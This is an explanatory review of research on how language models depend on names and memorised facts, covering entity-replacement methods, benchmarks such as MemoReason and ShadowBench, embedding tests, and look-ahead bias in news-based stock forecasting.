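Real rival accounts often describe the same event but disagree about who was responsible. For *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage*, Mohanty, Sabadyn and colleagues (2026) collected 246,229 articles on the war between Russia and Ukraine from eleven outlets in five countries. In an exploratory analysis, they found that outlets rarely rebut each other and instead attribute the same events to different people. For instance, the Russian agency TASS and the Ukrainian outlet Censor both mention Bucha, witnesses and violence, but TASS cites residents who accuse Ukrainian nationalists of brutal crimes, while Censor cites eyewitnesses who accuse the Russian army of the killings there.

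However, real accounts can also contain cues in their wording that a matched test would remove. Mohanty and colleagues found that Russian and Chinese outlets favoured terms such as "special military operation", while Ukrainian outlets wrote more about civilian casualties. A model could use such phrases to sort many sentences by outlet without identifying who did what.

Human100 seems to have no published results from a current model. *Word-Level Text Unmixing via Evidence-Preserving Ownership Routing with Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests a related task, in which two to four texts are interleaved word by word and models sort the words back. The paper's own 4-billion-weight model assigned 77.5% of the words correctly when the texts were least alike and 72.7% when they were most alike. The groups had the same numbers of texts and words and the same degree of mixing, but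 He and colleagues stress that the comparison is descriptive, so similarity may not be the cause. The texts were also short and general, not rival news reports.

In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, the closest recent test on news, Hossain and Karmaker (2026) gave 14 open models two texts on the same event or topic. The models had to find every pair of statements that conflict, every pair that agree, and every statement found in only one text. The texts include news about disasters, accidents and attacks, as well as political articles and peer reviews. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, had an F1 of 48.6% for conflicts and 61.1% for agreements, but over 75% for unique statements.

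When Hossain and Karmaker gave the same model a single pair of statements and asked whether they conflicted, its F1 was 87.3%. This isn't directly comparable with its score for searching two whole texts, because guessing does much better on a yes-or-no question than on a search. In an intermediate test, the model was given the relevant statements from each text and only had to pair them up, and it scored 74.9%. So it usually recognises a contradiction when given the two statements, and much of the difficulty is in finding which statements belong together.

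General similarity is a poor guide in that search. When Hossain and Karmaker used a small embedding model to find the most similar sentence in the other text, it picked the right one for 63% of agreements but only 37% of conflicts. Of 300 sampled errors by Gemma-4-31B, 22% were matches between statements on related subjects that neither agreed nor conflicted in the required way, much like the arms treaty error. Another 23% were mistakes in copying the right passage, which have little to do with understanding events.

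Training on the task raised the smaller Qwen-3-8B's score on conflicts from 22.7% to 50.8%, slightly above that of Gemma-4-31B, which was not trained on it. These scores have a ceiling below 100% because language models made the labels, and human checkers agreed with only 83% of the conflict labels. The test covers models of up to 35 billion weights with their reasoning modes off, so the strongest current systems may do considerably better.

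Even a strong model may not mention a conflict unless asked about it. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, inserted two invented sentences into real news articles, such as two that gave different surnames for the singer of the same made-up band. They then asked who the singer was. GPT-5.2 never gave both names in 2,400 trials with about 1,000 words of news, and did so in 13 of 2,400 trials with about 25,000 words.

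The prompt asked for only a name, and the models ran at their lowest reasoning effort. Removing the name-only instruction made them report more conflicts, but they still missed most. Östling and Kurfalı contrast this with earlier work in which the best models found about 60% of planted contradictions when the prompt told them to look for them. A model can find either sentence about the singer by matching the name, but it has to compare the two sentences to notice that they conflict.

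## Keeping the text and changing only the names

When a model trained on news does worse on everyday stories, the missing names are only one of several possible causes. Entity replacement helps separate the effect of names from most of the others. A researcher replaces the names in a text with placeholders, other real names or invented names, then tests the model on both versions. The events, length and style stay almost the same, so the names are the likely cause of any change in score.

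Names can help a model through memorised links between them or through repetition, and many forms of replacement remove only the links. Replacing "Khashoggi" with the same invented name throughout removes the link with "Istanbul", but the new name repeats wherever the old one did. Deleting all the names removes both the links and the repetition.

In the earlier example with made-up numbers, the names-only model would still score 87.5% on news where each name was consistently replaced with an invented one, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model didn't depend on names. If all names were deleted, this model and the one that combines names with events would both fall to 50%, as they did on the stories, and only a ranking test would distinguish them.

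### One passage, five rewrites

The first row of this table imitates an early news report on Khashoggi's disappearance. The other rows change its names in different ways.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Jamal Khashoggi entered the Saudi consulate in Istanbul on Tuesday. Two days later, Turkish police said that Khashoggi had not come out. His fiancée was still waiting. |
| Names deleted | entered the consulate in on Tuesday. Two days later, police said that had not come out. His fiancée was still waiting. |
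| Generic phrases | The man entered the consulate in the city on Tuesday. Two days later, the police said that the man had not come out. His fiancée was still waiting. |
| Numbered placeholders | PERSON 1 entered the NATIONALITY 1 consulate in CITY 1 on Tuesday. Two days later, NATIONALITY 2 police said that PERSON 1 had not come out. His fiancée was still waiting. |
| Other real names | Miguel Santos entered the Brazilian consulate in Hamburg on Tuesday. Two days later, German police said that Santos had not come out. His fiancée was still waiting. |
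| Invented names | Tarvel Quendric entered the Maldorian consulate in Osteveth on Tuesday. Two days later, Velnish police said that Quendric had not come out. His fiancée was still waiting. |

Deleting names leaves ungrammatical sentences such as "police said that had not come out". A model has seen few sentences like this, so it may do worse because of the grammar. Deletion also removes the evidence that the man who went in is the man who didn't come out, although "his" still suggests that a man was involved.

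Replacing names with generic phrases keeps the grammar intact. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026) sets out rules for this, such as using "the man" or "the organization" and merging the phrase with any title or article in front of it. But if a text mentions two men, a reader of "The man accused the man" can't tell who accused whom, and two accounts can differ on that point.

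Numbered placeholders distinguish people but look unlike ordinary text. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) describes a program trained on texts with placeholders to find names. It learned to find only the placeholders and never detected a real name. Using realistic fake names instead avoided this problem.

The numbering of placeholders also matters when two articles are mixed. If both articles start at PERSON 1, that placeholder wrongly connects them. If the second starts at PERSON 2, a repeated placeholder reveals which sentences belong together, just as a repeated name did.

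Other real names look natural, but they have associations of their own and must agree with the rest of the text. If "Hamburg" replaced "Istanbul" but the police stayed Turkish, the contradiction might cause a model to make errors. The rules in *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* require the same replacement for every mention, an entity of the same type and a gender that matches the pronouns. Even a name of the right type may not fit. In *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026), a program drew names at random from the right type and language for 140 test sentences in 35 languages, and only 97 of the names passed review.

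Invented names have no such associations, but they are strange words. A model may lose track of "Quendric" more easily than "Santos", and a passage full of such names may read like fantasy.

All these methods can also miss part of what they should replace. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) reports that replacing only the exact word left the answer visible in about a third of cases, for example because "Catholicism" also appeared as "Catholic". Each form then needs a matching replacement, so that "a devout Catholic" becomes "a devout Jain" and not "a devout Jainism".

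Software that finds names makes further mistakes. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trains models on text without names, but the software it used missed 10–13% of mentions. The method also generally gave "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different placeholders, so one man appeared to be two people. Descriptions can also reveal who someone is. Many readers would recognise a Saudi journalist who wrote for The Washington Post and vanished in a consulate, even if the text changed his name.

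Sometimes the names are necessary. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a question about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, which nobody can answer when the options are placeholders. In other examples, anonymised text led a model to a wrong conclusion or, by luck, to the right one. A lower score after replacement is therefore good evidence of a shortcut only if the rewritten text still contains everything a reader needs to answer correctly.

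### MemoReason

For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) chose 100 passages, mostly the opening sections of Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects, with some news articles about attacks. They wrote 12 questions for each passage and produced ten fictitious versions of it, replacing the real names with invented ones and changing the numbers and dates.

The 12 questions combine four question types with three answer types. A question may ask for something stated in the passage, a calculation, reasoning about time, or some other inference. Its answer may change with the new names and numbers, stay the same, or be missing from the passage, in which case the model should say so.

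One fictitious passage, which seems to come from the article on France, describes the liberation of Velanthor in 1938 and the formation of the Sovereign Pact Stability Council in 1949. The question is how many years passed between the two events. A model can work out the answer, 11, from the passage, but memorized facts about France won't help.

The replacements had to follow rules. If a passage reports 14 casualties, 9 injured and 5 dead, the new numbers must also add up. Dates must stay in order, lifespans must be realistic, and the adjective for an invented country must match its name. An AI model drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people checked them in about 200 hours of work, correcting almost half of the questions and answers. The team also searched the web and Wikipedia to check that the invented names didn't belong to anything real.

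For each question $i$, Tighidet and colleagues compare the model's score on the real passage with its average over the ten fictitious ones:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{Y}_i^{\,\text{fictitious}} - Y_i^{\,\text{real}}$$

Because both scores come from the same question, a difference can't arise because one set of questions happened to be harder. These are the results for all nine models, in percent and percentage points:

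| Model | All questions, real | All questions, fictitious | Change on reasoning questions with new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67 | 92.30 | −7.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.67 | 90.28 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.75 | 88.80 | −6.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.75 | 87.65 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.08 | 86.34 | −6.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 87.25 | 85.91 | −6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.25 | 76.88 | −6.6 |
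| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.92 | 75.61 | −8.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.25 | 66.42 | −7.8 |

The last column covers the calculation, time and inference questions whose answers change. All nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower on these, and every drop was statistically significant. The drops were largest on inference questions, at 7.4 to 15.7 points. Even when the passage stated the new answer outright, every model scored somewhat lower, six of them significantly.

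The drops over all questions are smaller because two thirds of the questions have an unchanged answer or no answer. On reasoning questions with unchanged answers, only three models did significantly worse. Results on questions without an answer showed no clear pattern.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 still answered 92.30% of questions correctly in a world where it recognised nothing, so it clearly can read a passage and reason about it. But its error rate rose from 4.33% to 7.70%, a factor of 1.78. In this respect it is like the combined model in the invented example.

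More reasoning didn't close the gap between real and fictitious passages. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, beat OLMo-3-7B-Instruct by 15.0 points on reasoning questions about real passages but by only 12.6 points on those about fictitious ones. When Tighidet and colleagues varied how much reasoning GPT-OSS-20B did, the gap was 3.10 points at low effort, 4.35 at medium and 4.36 at high, though the increase may be due to chance.

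### Why half a replacement can be worse than a whole one

Tighidet and colleagues also tried replacing between 10% and 90% of the names and numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worst when they replaced 80%, scoring 91.88%, and recovered slightly to 92.30% when they replaced all of them. Five of the six other models they tested this way showed a similar pattern. The recoveries are all below one point, and Tighidet and colleagues say these figures alone don't establish that the recoveries are significant.

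Still, there is a plausible reason for them. A half-rewritten passage might have Charles de Gaulle founding an invented council, or put a real war in the wrong decade. The model then has to work from statements that contradict what it has learned about real people and events, whereas a fully invented world contradicts much less of it.

If software that replaces names misses one mention in ten, the text will contain a mix of old and new names. A drop in the score may then come from the resulting contradictions rather than from the loss of familiar names.

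### Familiarity without copied answers

A model might do worse on fictitious passages because it ignores them and answers from parametric memory, meaning what it stored in its weights during training. If so, it should often answer questions about these passages with the real-world facts. For the question about Velanthor, it would give the number of years that passed in France.

Tighidet and colleagues found that wrong answers rarely repeated the real fact. On reasoning questions, their measure of how often this happened was between 1.0% and 3.2%, depending on the model. They conclude that familiarity helps models in some way other than supplying the finished answer.

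These percentages probably understate the copying, though. For a similar set of rates in an appendix, Tighidet and colleagues took the share of copied answers among the failures on each question and averaged it over all questions, counting questions without failures as zero. The main results seem to use the same method. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 41 times on questions whose answers the passage stated, and its rate is given as 1.0%. If that were a plain share of the 41 failures, it would amount to less than half an answer.

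We can work out how much copying the average could hide. There were 300 reasoning questions with new answers, each with ten fictitious versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of 2.01% therefore allows at most

$$0.0201 \times 300 \times 10 \approx 60$$

copied answers among its 325 failures, or about 19%. For the other models, the upper limits are between 3% and 15%. So copying explains only a minority of the failures even in the worst case, and the main conclusion holds.

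Another possible objection is that invented names don't prompt a model to recall the real facts. Tighidet and colleagues checked this by keeping the real names and changing only the numbers and dates. If a model recited facts about France, its answers should then contradict the altered text. Across four models, the rate stayed between 1.95% and 3.22%, although these figures have the same problem with averaging.

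Nobody knows yet what familiarity does instead. Familiar names may make the people in a passage easier for a model to track, or information learned in training may help it rule out implausible answers. If simple exposure to the names were the reason, passages whose names appear more often in the training text should show larger drops. Tighidet and colleagues counted how often the names occurred in OLMo-3-7B-Think's training text and found no clear relationship between frequency and the size of the drop (a correlation of −0.10, with a margin of error that includes zero).

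### Names or numbers?

The main experiment can't tell us how much of the drop is due to names, because the numbers and dates changed too. An appendix separates them for three models, on the 400 questions whose answers stay the same:

| Model | Real passage | New numbers and dates only | New names only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 58.25 | 57.65 | 54.47 | 53.65 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 74.50 | 73.75 | 73.17 | 71.70 |
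| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 86.50 | 82.05 | 84.77 | 82.55 |

Changing only the names lowered the scores by 1.3 to 3.8 points, but only the drop for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct was statistically significant. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, changing the numbers lowered the score more than changing the names did. These results suggest that names have some effect, but not that they are the main reason for the drops.

The models lost 6.5 to 8.1 points on a different set of questions, ones whose answers changed. Tighidet and colleagues don't report how the models did on those questions when only the names were changed. Their published data include a names-only version of the passages, so anyone could run that experiment. Until someone does, it would be wrong to attribute the drop to names.

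*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) comes closer to a test of names alone. It presents 508 multiple-choice questions about dialogue scenes in which politeness may hide hostility. The researchers replaced the characters' names with two sets of pseudonyms and kept the plot, the dialogue, and the characters' ranks and relationships. They excluded 17 questions, including those that depended on a name.

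Four models scored 3.5 to 9.7 points lower on average with the new names. A fifth model, which had special training for the task, kept its score. The four models must have been using the original names, since nothing else important had changed. But they answered with their reasoning modes off. The experiment also doesn't show whether the names helped them recall a known plot or helped in some other way.

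### When a shared name outweighs the story

Text-embedding models turn a text into one vector, so that programs can compare texts by the cosine between their vectors. Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, tested how much names affect these vectors. In one example, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. A second text tells the same story in different words but calls the man Jelani. In a third, Alejandro tracks down the injured bird and eats it. Of 14 embedding models, 13 gave the two Alejandro stories a higher similarity score than the two stories in which the bird is fed.

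The wording may have contributed to this, because the second story says "wounded" where the other two say "injured". To separate the two influences, Manchanda and Shivaswamy wrote ten sets of three texts along these lines and compared four versions of each. They measured AUC, here the probability that a pair with the same meaning gets a higher similarity than a pair with different meanings:

| Version | AUC across the 14 models |
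|---|---|
| Same meaning has new names, different meaning has the old names | 0.07–0.71 |
| All three texts have the same names | 0.92–1.00 |
| Names deleted | 0.94–1.00 |
| Names replaced by placeholders | 0.88–1.00 |

In the first version, 13 of the 14 models did worse than guessing. When the names no longer differed but the rest of the wording stayed the same, those models were almost always right. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, for example, rose from 0.21 to 1.00 after the names were deleted. The names therefore caused most of the errors by outweighing the information the models had about the events.

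The experiment used only ten sets, which the researchers wrote to bring out the problem, so it can't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary text. It does show how a method that groups sentences by similarity could go wrong on a mixture of rival accounts that use the same names and differ only in the events.

Manchanda and Shivaswamy also took many film summaries and made 20 versions of each by replacing the names of people and countries at random. The average similarity between versions of the same summary ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, depending on the model. They argue that it should be close to 1 because the plot is the same. This is debatable, since people also use embeddings to find texts about a particular person. They don't compare these figures with the similarity between different plots, so it is hard to say how serious the deviation is.

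When the researchers used embeddings to rate summaries, deleting the names brought most models' ratings closer to human ones, but it lowered voyage-3-lite's rank correlation with human ratings from 0.359 to 0.322.

### When the name is needed to find a fact

In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) removed names from questions that models had to answer from memory. Each question gives one fact about "the subject", and the model has to choose another. The wrong options are true of similar subjects. When the subject is a person, those subjects share the person's gender and approximate age. The control questions include the name.

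On little-known actors, GPT-5.4 scored 56.9% without the name, 20.6 points lower than with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 61.7%, 16.7 points lower. Maharjan and Liu conclude that language models' knowledge is tied to names, and they call the name a "mandatory" trigger for recalling that knowledge reliably.

Names help models a great deal with obscure people, but models don't always need them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right about famous actors 98.5% of the time without the name. Models that reasoned before answering could sometimes work out who the subject was and write the name down themselves.

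Without the name, the models also have to identify the person first. A film expert would find that harder too, so the drop doesn't show that the models took a shortcut. In MemoReason, by contrast, the passage contains everything a model needs, and a reader who understood it would do equally well with either set of names. ShadowBench shows that names help models retrieve facts, which may partly explain why familiar passages are easier for them, but it doesn't test whether they can tell which events fit together.

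### Studies that found little or no effect

Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026), in *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, found no consistent difference between using real and invented names. They asked nine models with 1 to 12 billion weights about 1,742 facts in five languages. In a typical question, someone travelling to a certain country on business has to fill in government forms, and the model must give the country's official language. The traveller has either a common real name or an invented one that doesn't occur in several large collections of text.

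Some models did slightly better with real names and others slightly worse. In English, it also made little difference whether the real name was English, Arabic, Japanese, Korean or Chinese. LLaMA-8B, for instance, scored between 79.3% and 80.0% with all five.

This doesn't contradict MemoReason, because the answer doesn't depend on the traveller. The official language depends on the country, which keeps its real name throughout. The experiment shows that models can ignore an irrelevant name. To test whether models depend on a relevant name, Liu and colleagues would have had to invent the country as well and state its official language in the text.

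The other apparent counterexample concerns programs that find names in a text and label them as people, places or organisations. The older ones did depend on names from their training data. Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva (2017), in *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition*, tested three such programs on news, social media and other texts. The programs' average F1 was 76.7% for names in the training data and 53.8% for new names. The new names also came in different sentences, which may have been harder, so this wasn't a replacement test.

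Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, asked whether large language models still do this task from memory. They trained eight models to label names, once with the usual labels and once with arbitrary letters, so that a person was "B" instead of "PER". Across four comparisons, the average F1 changed by only −0.17 to +0.02 points. They conclude that the models recognise names and don't just recall which label goes with which name.

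The experiment changed the labels but not the names in the text. A model that has memorised that Havel is a person can label his name "B" as easily as "PER". The experiment showed that the models had not memorised the answers in their original form, but it did not test how they would do with names they had never seen.

Some errors that Zhan and colleagues describe suggest that the models use what they have learned about names. One model labelled "Permian" in "Permian cash prices" as a place, probably because it had learned about the region, although the guidelines for that collection put such adjectives in a different class. The same model correctly found the name "Marcello Cuttitta", which an older program had missed, and Zhan and colleagues attribute this to its broad world knowledge.

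A better test would change the names and keep the sentences and labels. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* reports such experiments, which replaced the names of organisations with other real names. The results are consistent with some reliance on memorised names, but the new names may also have fitted their sentences less well.

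## News whose outcome the model already knows

The 2019 model could use a memorised name only to connect a sentence with other names and words from the news. Current large language models have trained on much of the web, including reports of an event and later reports of how it turned out. A familiar name can therefore lead such a model to recall the outcome, and the recalled answer may look like an inference from the events in the text.

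Predicting stock prices from headlines is a convenient way to study this, because every headline has a date and later prices soon show the outcome. Researchers usually run a backtest, in which they give the model old headlines and calculate what an investor would have earned by following its answers. Look-ahead bias occurs when the model's forecasts draw on information from after the date of the text. It makes a backtest show higher returns than an investor could have earned at the time.

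On 28 July 2020, for example, a headline said that Kodak's stock had tripled on a loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026) describes a model that called this good news with full confidence, and the stock rose 318% the next day. The model may have worked out that the loan was good for Kodak, or it may have learned about the rise from wide press coverage. To find out, the researchers ask a second question that gives only the company's name and the next day's date. The model must say whether the stock went up or down, or answer "unknown".

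Slides for a *Discussion* (2026) of this test express the idea in a formula:

$$\hat{\mu}_t = \mu(X_t) + L_t\,\varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_t$ is the model's forecast, $\mu(X_t)$ is what anyone could have predicted from the information available at the time, and $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is the surprise in the outcome. $L_t$ is the share of that surprise the model has memorized. The forecast equals $\mu(X_t)$ when $L_t$ is 0 and the actual outcome when $L_t$ is 1. If forecasts are more accurate for days when the model is more likely to answer "up" or "down" than "unknown", memorization is contributing to the forecasts.

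### Headlines about "Blahblahblah"

In an early study, *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) addressed the problem by removing the names from headlines. They used GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, to classify each headline as good, bad or uncertain for a company's stock in the short term. They then simulated buying the stocks with good news, betting against those with bad news, and holding each position for about a day.

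Glasserman and Lin then replaced the company's name with "Blahblahblah" and repeated the test. They also replaced the names of its products, since a headline about a new iPhone would give away Apple. They had 129,431 headlines from the web and 181,908 from Thomson Reuters, all from 2015 to 2022. The Thomson Reuters headlines covered only large companies. These are the average daily returns in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point:

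| Headlines | Period | With names | Without names | p-value of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Before the cutoff | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters | Before the cutoff | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| Web | After the cutoff | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters | After the cutoff | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

If GPT-3.5 had profited from remembered outcomes, names should have raised the returns before the cutoff. They lowered them. Glasserman and Lin explain this by dividing the effect of names into two parts:

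$$\text{return with names} - \text{return without names} = L + D$$

$L$ is look-ahead bias, which they assume is at least zero because knowing the next day's price can only help. $D$, which they call distraction, is every other effect of knowing which company the headline is about. For Thomson Reuters the difference before the cutoff is −3.10, so $D$ must be −3.10 or lower. The model's general knowledge of the companies therefore hurt more than any remembered prices helped.

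One headline reported that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 called this bad for Allergan's stock when the headline included the company's name and good when the name was hidden. The stock rose 6% in the next trading period, but the deal failed six months later and the stock fell 15%. Glasserman and Lin suggest that the model may have learned about the failure in training. If so, its answer reflected the deal's later failure instead of the stock's next move, which it had to predict. But the model's stated reason was that the deal could bring debt and integration problems, which mostly affect a buyer, so it may just have confused the roles of the two companies.

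Glasserman and Lin also argue that names made GPT-3.5 overconfident. On web headlines where the model was wrong with the name and neutral without it, the investor lost 242 basis points on average. Where it was neutral with the name and wrong without it, the average loss was 97. The first case made up 1.70% of the headlines and the second 20.48%, so averaged over all headlines, the investor lost about 4 basis points from the first and about 20 from the second. Overconfidence can't explain the lower returns with names unless the large losses fell on days with few trades, when each trade counted for more.

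It doesn't explain the Thomson Reuters result much better. When the model was neutral without the name, seeing the name led to a correct answer in 5.17% of headlines, with an average gain of 141 basis points, and to a wrong one in 4.99%, with an average loss of 138. The gains and losses nearly cancel out, and it is still unclear why returns were higher without names.

The replacement also left some clues in place. One headline became "'Halo Infinite' delayed, will not debut with new Blahblahblah", and anyone who knows the game can tell that the company is Microsoft.

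### Keeping the names and changing what the model has read

Look-ahead bias is easier to isolate if the headlines stay the same and the training data change. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve models with 1.3 billion weights, each trained from scratch on text up to a different year from 2013 to 2024. In a test on headlines covering 61,000 combinations of company and day, models whose training data included the outcome period earned a premium of 26.4 basis points per standard deviation, significant at the 1% level. Training on the outcomes can therefore make even a model this small look more skilful than it is.

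Training a very large model afresh for each year would cost too much. Merchant and Levy, in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, instead adjust a large model's word probabilities as it generates text, using two small models, one trained on the information to remove and the other on the information to keep. Both approaches leave the names in the text, where they may still be useful.

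### How much useful information anonymising removes

An annual income of $10 million would be a disaster for Apple but excellent news for a company that had never made a profit. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Anonymization and Information Loss* to argue that a name can be legitimate context. A model that reads "FIRM_1's annual income is NUMBER_1" can't tell the two cases apart.

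They measured the loss on transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss their company's results with investors. For each transcript, GPT-4o-mini estimated the probability that the company's credit rating would fall in the next twelve months. The 2,488 transcripts date from November 2023 to December 2024, after the model's reported knowledge cutoff of October 2023. The model can't have learned these outcomes in training, so $L$ is zero and any effect of anonymising must have another cause.

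In their framework, the score from the anonymised text is a noisy copy of the score from the original:

$$A = \rho R + u$$

$R$ is the original score and $A$ the anonymised one, both standardised. $\rho$ is the correlation between them, and $u$ is noise unrelated to the outcome. If this is right, $A$ should predict downgrades less well than $R$ and add nothing to the prediction once $R$ is known.

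Wu and colleagues anonymised the transcripts in two ways. In the first, a standard program replaced names, numbers and dates with numbered placeholders. In the second, a language model masked the identifying terms and tested whether the company was still recognisable. If it was, the model also paraphrased the text, for up to three rounds.

| Version of the transcript | Rise in downgrade probability per standard deviation of the score | Companies that GPT-4o-mini could still name |
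|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.1 points | |
| Numbered placeholders | 4.7 points | 66.88% |
| Masked and paraphrased | 4.9 points | 9.04% |

Anonymising the news removed a fifth or more of the predictive signal. When Wu and colleagues used the original and anonymised scores together, the anonymised scores added no detectable signal, as the framework predicts.

The two methods lost about the same amount of signal, although the model could still name two thirds of the companies after the first and fewer than a tenth after the second. If the original score's advantage had come only from the company's identity, the first method should have preserved more of it. The details removed from the text therefore seem to matter as well. Keeping only numbers and dates raised the figure from 4.7 to 5.8 points, and keeping only people and organisations raised it by the same amount. Keeping only places raised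 it to just 4.9.

Wu and colleagues asked the model to rate ten credit-risk factors and support each rating with a quotation. When it read the version with placeholders, the model returned to the same passage for only 34% of its original quotations about a company's competitive position. It might also switch some passages if it read the same transcript twice. When the model rated a factor in both versions, it tended to rate the anonymised one more pessimistically, whether or not it quoted the same passage. By their calculation, different readings of the same passages caused about 59% of the loss, and different choices of passage caused the rest.

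The loss was smaller in other tasks. Wu and colleagues compared the model's judgment of a call's mood with the stock's return, and anonymising weakened the relationship by about 6%. The loss was also modest on 52,716 news headlines, although names, numbers and other entities made up 38% of the text. Names and numbers helped GPT-4o-mini here, whereas names had apparently hurt GPT-3.5. If the model could have remembered the outcomes, a similar drop might also have occurred because anonymising kept it from recalling them.

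### Hiding the company completely

The masking and paraphrasing method comes from Engelberg, Manela and colleagues (2025), who call it entity neutering. According to their abstract, the process repeats until a separate language model can't recognise the company. After they processed over 500,000 financial news articles this way, ChatGPT and other models identified the company no more often than chance. When the company stayed hidden, the model's judgement of an article's sentiment matched its judgement of the original more than 90% of the time, and both versions predicted returns about equally well.

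Engelberg and colleagues treat the remaining difference between the two versions as an upper bound on look-ahead bias, which is valid only if $D$ is not negative. The same subtraction would give an upper bound of −3.10 basis points for Glasserman and Lin's Thomson Reuters headlines, but the bias cannot be below zero. A small difference could mean that the model remembered little, or that helpful memories and harmful impressions cancelled each other out.

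A combination of details can identify a company in a text that doesn't name it, even if none of the details is unique to that company. Greve and Sablica (2025), in *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus*, give the example of a 2015 earnings call by the chip maker AMD. With the names of the company and its executives removed, many language models could still recognise the call because it mentioned a "Financial Analyst Day" on May 6 in New York.

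Greve and Sablica break up such combinations by swapping entities between similar passages from different companies. For example, AMD's event might then take place in late March in Texas. The passages still contain real names and dates, each occurring as often in the whole collection as before. In their tests, the swaps made it significantly harder for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to name the company. But a swapped date can make a text contradict itself, which would be a serious flaw in a test of whether events fit together.

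### Everyday stories and news compared

Vallurupalli and Ferraro (2025), in *CoRE*, provide a rare comparison between stories and news for current types of model. A model reads a text and a statement about how someone's plan turned out, then says whether the statement is true, false or uncertain. The everyday texts are ROCStories and versions that crowd workers had slightly altered. The news consists of 125 New York Times stories. The scores are averages of the F1 for each of the three answers:

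| Model | Everyday stories | News |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.57 | 0.37 |

The average drop is 0.11. Vallurupalli and Ferraro attribute it to the greater complexity of news and to the models' knowledge of past events, but they don't measure the two separately. Much of the drop comes from false statements, whose average F1 fell from 0.72 to 0.46, while the average for true statements fell from 0.82 to 0.72. F1 also tends to fall when an answer is rarer, so the larger fall for false statements isn't necessarily a sign that the models remembered the events.

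Vallurupalli and Ferraro's clearest example of models relying on memory is a text in which George Bush, pressed by reporters, repeatedly rules out raising taxes. The statement to judge is that he did not raise taxes, and the expected answer is "true". Both Llama models answered "false" no matter how much of the text they were given. Bush did raise taxes as president, and Vallurupalli and Ferraro conclude that the models used this knowledge instead of the text.

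The expected answer is debatable, though. A promise doesn't establish what someone later did, so a careful reader who had never heard of Bush should answer "uncertain". The models that answered "false" probably relied on memory, but answering "true" doesn't show good reasoning about events either. Running the same 125 stories with the names replaced would give a better estimate of how much the models rely on memory.

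### Stories that are no longer new

The everyday stories in this comparison may also be in the models' training data, because ROCStories has been public since 2016 and any web text collected since then may include it. The 2019 test avoided this problem because the model learned its task from news alone. If a current model has memorised a story, it can reassemble the sentences without matching names or understanding events. Replacing the characters' names might not prevent this, because the rest of the wording would be unchanged.

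Vallurupalli and Ferraro point out that Flan-T5's training tasks included the Story Cloze Test, which comes from the same project as ROCStories. They believe this is why Flan-T5 did well when given only part of a story or none of it. Training on the task itself is a stronger form of exposure than having the stories somewhere in the training text. But many developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders often can't tell what a model was trained on, let alone what it has memorised.

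Altered stories offer a partial check on whether a model is reciting. The crowd workers made 5,715 versions in which a small edit changes a condition and sometimes the outcome. When the outcome changes, a model that recited the original story would get it wrong. But the altered versions are now public, so a model may have seen them in training too. The same is true of Wikipedia passages, news archives and the other public collections in this field.

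### Texts from after the cutoff

New texts are the obvious substitute, but a model's knowledge doesn't end exactly at its official cutoff date. In *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo on weekly news quizzes dated June 2022 to September 2024, without giving it any articles. Its accuracy was higher on the older quizzes and dropped sharply around March 2023, although its reported cutoff was December 2023. Even on later quizzes it beat the 25% expected from guessing, probably because common sense rules out some of the options.

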